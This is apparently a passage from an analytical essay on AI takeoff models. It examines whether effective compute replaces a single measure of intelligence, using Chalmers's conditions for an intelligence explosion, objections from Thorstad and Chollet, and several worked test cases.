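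The most striking result, and the most preliminary, came in August 2026, when Halstead reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was on a par with "expert humans" in P-Zero Research's test of taste, which uses tasks with verifiable answers. In the model with Kokotajlo's December 2025 parameters, AI reaches the taste of the median AI company researcher around May 2030, when it makes coding about ten times as fast. By August 2026 he estimated that AI was making coding only about twice as fast. If the result carries over to real research, AI's taste is much further ahead of its coding than in the model, and the stage between the Automated Coder and the best human researcher could be short.

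Results on whole projects are less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI agents did the engineering on research projects, but that the original authors rejected the resulting papers. Poor interpretation or writing can sink a paper as well as a poor choice of experiments, so this doesn't isolate taste, but it does suggest that the agents' engineering is ahead of their other research skills. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, but they also cite AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. Anthropic still regarded taste as the one part of research that clearly belonged to people, according to a summary of its June article in the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*.

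None of these tests measures T as the AI Futures Model defines it, the value gained per experiment in a company's own research. An AI company could measure it by giving several teams the same chips and coding tools, having people choose the experiments on some teams and AI choose them on others, and comparing the improvements each team finds. The commenter who summarised the model's equations thought that experiments on taste had become possible and that someone needed to run them.

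## Does effective compute remove the need for a single measure of intelligence?

Research taste, as the AI Futures Model defines it, is narrower than intelligence, but it is still a single number whose growth leads to further growth. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers worked out how much of Good's argument still holds without any measure of intelligence. His conditions are a useful standard for judging takeoff models.

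### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers first presents Good's argument on the assumption that some measure gives every system an intelligence value. He then drops the assumption, because critics can deny that intelligence is a single thing, or that a measure that works for people also works for machines. In its place he uses *cognitive capacities*, specific abilities on which people can compare systems. The new argument needs three things:

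1. A self-amplifying capacity G. Increases in G go along with proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems with G.
2. The ability of people to create systems with more G than they have themselves.
3. A capacity H that people care about and that is correlated with G, so that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

Then G explodes and H explodes with it, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. In Good's argument, intelligence plays both roles.

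Chalmers states the first condition formally and calls it *strict tracking*. Let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can create in another system. Whenever one system in the chain has, say, 10% more G than another, it must also have at least 10% more G′. Suppose people create a system with 10% more programming ability than their own. If strict tracking holds, that system can create one that is at least another 10% better, and so on, so programming ability grows a hundredfold within 49 generations. Chalmers also considers the possibility that the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

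H only has to track G loosely, meaning that for every level of H, some level of G guarantees it. If H is the logarithm of G, it meets this condition because it grows without limit, though slowly. If H is 1 − 1/G, it doesn't meet the condition because it never reaches 1, even though it rises whenever G does.

These definitions leave out time. In Jones's equation, any team could reach any level of technology if it worked for long enough, so G′ has to mean what a system can create within a fixed period, such as a year. Suppose that a number of AI researchers proportional to A works for that year. Jones's equation then gives

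(A_next / A)^β = 1 + c · A^(λ−β)

where A_next is the level at the end of the year and c is a constant. Strict tracking requires that A_next/A not fall as A rises, and this holds if λ is at least β, or in other words if r is at least 1. Chalmers's condition on G is therefore almost the same as the condition for acceleration in the takeoff models. They require r to be above 1 because at exactly 1 technology grows by the same factor every year and doesn't speed up.

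Chalmers also shows how to weaken his conditions:

- Tracking has to hold only within one type of system, such as a family of architectures, and only for as many generations as the explosion needs.
- Two capacities can amplify each other even if neither amplifies itself.
- H can rise in side products of the main chain. Design ability probably doesn't track happiness, for example, but it might track the ability to create happy systems.

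### The models' argument in four premises

No single takeoff model states its argument in this form, but a forecast that software progress alone will lead to superintelligence needs something like these premises:

1. One number, software efficiency A, describes how good an AI company's methods are.
2. With chips and staff fixed, research output rises with A.
3. Returns to research stay above the threshold, r > 1, over many doublings of A.
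4. AI's general capability rises along with research output.

In Chalmers's terms, premises 1 to 3 make software efficiency G, and premise 4 makes general capability H.

Premise 1 involves intelligence only through the yardstick used to decide when two systems perform equally well. The best objection is that A changes with the yardstick, and that its growth depends on the order in which researchers make their discoveries. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the wider idea behind a single yardstick, the linear model of intelligence, which places all intelligent beings at least roughly on one scale from less to more intelligent. The best reply, from Chalmers's first weakening, is that A only has to order the systems that one company builds in succession, which usually have a lot in common. The loop inside each company could still run even if different companies' systems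 were impossible to compare.

Premise 2 assumes little about intelligence if greater efficiency means more copies, because nobody has to rank systems by ability. If greater efficiency means better researchers, the premise assumes that effective compute predicts research skill, which is a much stronger claim.

The best objection to the stronger claim is in David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers had defended the link between intelligence and design ability with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing was only a fairly small amount better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems.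 Limiting the argument to design ability doesn't help either, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

Takeoff models mostly avoid this confusion because they use the same quantity, research output, as both the input and the result of the feedback loop. A forecaster would reintroduce the confusion by treating a higher score on Epoch's index as greater research skill.

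### Thorstad's objections to fast growth

Premise 3 assumes nothing about whether intelligence is one quantity. Thorstad mostly criticizes growth assumptions like Premise 3, and he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept. So replacing intelligence with effective compute does nothing by itself to answer him.

His main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem because it comes from the subject itself, regardless of who studies it.

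Takeoff models already include this effect as β, and the semiconductor figures show why it needn't stop a feedback loop. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, or roughly 21.5 times over the period, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. That gives an r of about 5. If research labour had grown in proportion to transistor counts, as it does in Solomonoff's toy model, progress would have accelerated strongly even though ideas were getting much harder to find. (Chip research also needs factories and capital, which AI labour alone doesn't supply.)

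Bottlenecks are a bigger problem. Thorstad uses an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors, in which nine tenths of an algorithm can speed up and the last tenth can't, so the algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. François Chollet makes a similar point in the AI Podcast Clips interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This objection applies fully to takeoff models. The more detailed ones address it by including bottlenecks, but whether they still predict acceleration depends on numbers that researchers have hardly measured, such as how well AI labour can replace experiments.

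Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Part of this pattern comes from how performance is measured, since Elo ratings in chess and Go are already logarithmic. Intelligence also doesn't have to keep pace with compute in takeoff models where efficiency only adds copies, because doubling the number of copies doubles the labour.

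The objection is stronger if efficiency is supposed to produce better researchers. Suppose the research skill of an AI system, measured in equivalent copies, rises only with the logarithm of its effective compute. Each doubling of efficiency then adds a smaller fraction of a doubling of labour than the last, and the feedback loop eventually slows down.

Thorstad's last objection is that returns at a single point in history, especially an early one, don't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. Estimates of r for AI have the same weakness, because they come from a period when people did the research and compute kept growing. The best reply is to defend a smaller claim, such as Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up, which needs only about 8.5 doublings of efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that researchers achieved more than that at the frontier between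 2012 and 2023, though not with fixed compute. Thorstad is attacking the much bigger claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he says that some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration.

### Chollet's objection to general intelligence

Premise 4 requires something like general intelligence, because improvement at research has to bring improvement elsewhere. Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. In a 2017 essay, he argued from the *no free lunch theorem* that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. The theorem states that no problem-solving method beats chance on average over all possible problems. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he adds that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on an implicit definition of intelligence.

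The fullest reply is MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.) The theorem averages over all possible worlds, most of which have no patterns to learn, but the real world has many. The reply compares methods of predicting coin flips:

- A fixed rule gives heads a 73% chance on every flip. It does best if that is the coin's true rate, and badly with most other coins.
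- Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads from the flips so far. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of one in six. With enough flips, it does well for a coin with any fixed rate.
- A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would only learn that heads come up a third of the time.

Each method works in a wider range of realistic settings than the one before, so it makes sense to call it more general. People can be called more general than octopuses in the same sense, because they can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, although neither evolved to do so.

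This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence doesn't exist, but it ranks methods only roughly, without showing how much more general one is than another. The order can also reverse on particular problems. For example, if the coin's true rate is 73%, the fixed rule beats Laplace's rule over the first few flips. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that intelligence explosion arguments require intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that all concepts exist. That may be enough for Good's word "better", but forecasting how fast general capability will rise also requires saying how much better.

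Much of Chollet's view is compatible with takeoff models. AI research is a specific problem, so the feedback loop can run on specialised skill. His view casts doubt only on the step from skill at research to skill at everything else. MIRI mentions AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and far surpassed human players without learning from human games. It shows that a system can quickly overtake knowledge that people built up over centuries, but its skill was limited to Go.

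*The Singularity is not coming*, an essay on Chollet's blog, raises a different worry, that accelerating inputs may produce only linear results. Physics, for example, did not improve fiftyfold between 1940 and 1990. The same could be true of AI. The combined scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rise by about 0.77 with each hundredfold increase in training compute. If software has the same effect as compute, the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation add about 1.04, almost exactly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

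So general capability rises by only one such step over the 17 months in which software progress becomes ten times as fast. If returns stayed the same, the next nine doublings would take about six weeks and add another step of the same size. General capability could therefore explode even if each doubling adds the same amount, but only if both the returns and the benchmark trend hold for much longer than the first nine doublings.

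### Four test cases

Suppose an AI company has one AI model working as a researcher and does nothing but reduce the cost of running it. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, with no increase in intelligence. Chalmers also treats gains in speed as separate from gains in intelligence.

How long this can continue depends on what "one model" means. A given network needs about the same number of FLOP for every token, so if the company keeps its network, it is mostly limited to using its chips better. To go further, it has to replace the network with a smaller one that does equally good research. It doesn't need a scale of ability to do this if the smaller network matches the old one on every research task. If the smaller one is better at some tasks and worse at others, someone has to decide how much each task counts.

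Premise 4 fails in this case if capability means the ability of a single system. MIRI argues that it matters little whether one agent or many do the work, as long as the whole pursues its goals coherently. On that view, a large enough population could count as more capable. But adding copies doesn't help with any task that no copy can do, which is why Tadepalli requires capability to improve as well as efficiency.

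A system might improve only at optimising training code. Chalmers describes a very similar case as a *correlation obstacle*, in which programming ability might amplify itself without any gain in science, diplomacy or other abilities that people care about.

Even in the narrow loop, faster training code doesn't reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, so it doesn't give the company extra copies. To keep the loop going, the company has to use the compute it saves to train a better optimiser, which then has to find further savings. Cunningham and colleagues expect such a loop to produce a growth spurt that ends when other parts of training become the bottleneck.

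General capability can still rise indirectly. If the optimiser lets the company train models with a tenth of the compute, the company can use the same chips to train a general model with ten times the effective compute. By the scores above, that gain equals a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though the optimiser has learned nothing about biology or law. Premise 4 then holds only if the company chooses to train general models and has suitable data for them.

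Suppose one company trains its system mostly on software projects and another mostly on images. The two systems have the same effective compute, but the first does 100 units of research and the second does 40. Research output then doesn't depend on effective compute alone, so premise 2 is false when used to compare companies.

The difference between 100 and 40 may not affect whether the loop accelerates. If each company's research output doubles whenever its efficiency doubles, the constant that separates the two figures drops out of the condition for acceleration, so both companies have the same threshold. With λ = 1, the second company progresses at 40% of the first company's speed at any given level of efficiency.

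A change in training data can mislead a forecaster. Suppose a company's efficiency doubles twice while its research output doubles three times. One of those three doublings came from training on software projects instead of images, a switch the company can't repeat. A forecaster who credits all three to efficiency concludes that each doubling of efficiency brings 1.5 doublings of research labour, when the true figure is 1. If λ/β is 0.8, multiplying it by 1.5 gives 1.2, which implies acceleration, instead of 0.8, which does not.

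If a new method achieves something the old method could not achieve with any amount of compute, its efficiency measured in the old method's compute is infinite or undefined, so premise 1 fails at the moment of discovery. MIRI gives a comparable example. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. More craftsmen with the same knowledge would have made little difference.

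A forecaster can start measuring effective compute again with the new method as the reference, and the condition for acceleration still makes sense between such discoveries. But no estimate of r covers the discoveries themselves, and the equation doesn't predict when the next one will come. In Tadepalli's model, a gain like this would appear as new tasks that AI can do, which would change his second quantity, capability. This case is the hardest for effective compute, because much of what people mean by greater intelligence is the ability to find designs that others could not have found with any amount of effort.

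### Is the assumption gone, moved or weaker?

The best argument that effective compute removes the need for a single measure of intelligence uses only quantities that AI companies could observe. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the speed of research, and the unit of capability cancels out of that calculation.

The feedback loop can run through several quantities at once. Cunningham and colleagues use a result by Davidson and others for quantities that grow together, such as efficiency, data and compute. They put the elasticities in a matrix, where each entry gives the percentage change in the speed at which one quantity grows when another rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of the feedback, is above 1.

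The same mathematics would work for separate abilities. Suppose a 1% gain in coding makes further progress in coding 0.5% faster and progress in research judgement 0.6% faster, while a 1% gain in judgement makes further progress in judgement 0.5% faster and progress in coding 0.6% faster. Neither ability could accelerate alone, because 0.5 is below 1. But the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so together they accelerate. This is Chalmers's case of two capacities that amplify each other, and it doesn't require combining coding and judgement into one score.

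This works in principle but is hard to put into practice for now, because a forecaster would need four elasticities instead of one, nobody has measured them, and they could change as the mix of abilities changes. Copies that take less compute to run avoid that problem, but only in models that assume enough intelligence at the start.

Models that predict how able future AI systems will be, such as Davidson's and the AI Futures Model, still assume a single measure, but it is effective compute instead of intelligence. Both rank all AI systems by effective compute, and in both a higher value helps to produce a still higher one. Effective compute is therefore a self-applicable scalar, measured in FLOP, and premises 2 and 4 assume such a scalar. The last two test cases are counterexamples to this assumption, as they would be to a single scale of intelligence. The change is still an improvement,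 because researchers can check whether systems with equal effective compute are equally good at research, which is more definite than anything they could check in Good's argument.

The claim that the assumption is weaker fits the test cases best. The loop requires one research-specific quantity to amplify itself within one company's line of systems, over perhaps nine doublings. This could happen even if the AI were poor at everything except research and nobody could rank different companies' systems against each other. But a research bottleneck that the AI couldn't remove would stop the loop, and a new method of the kind in the fourth case would make past estimates of r poor predictors of its future value.

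Chalmers defines general superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. To reach it, other abilities would have to keep rising with research skill instead of levelling off like 1 − 1/G. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would do so for an explosion to be interesting, partly because a good designer can create systems with abilities it lacks, but he considers the extent an open question. Abilities that depend on slow feedback from the world, such as drug design, are the most likely to lag.
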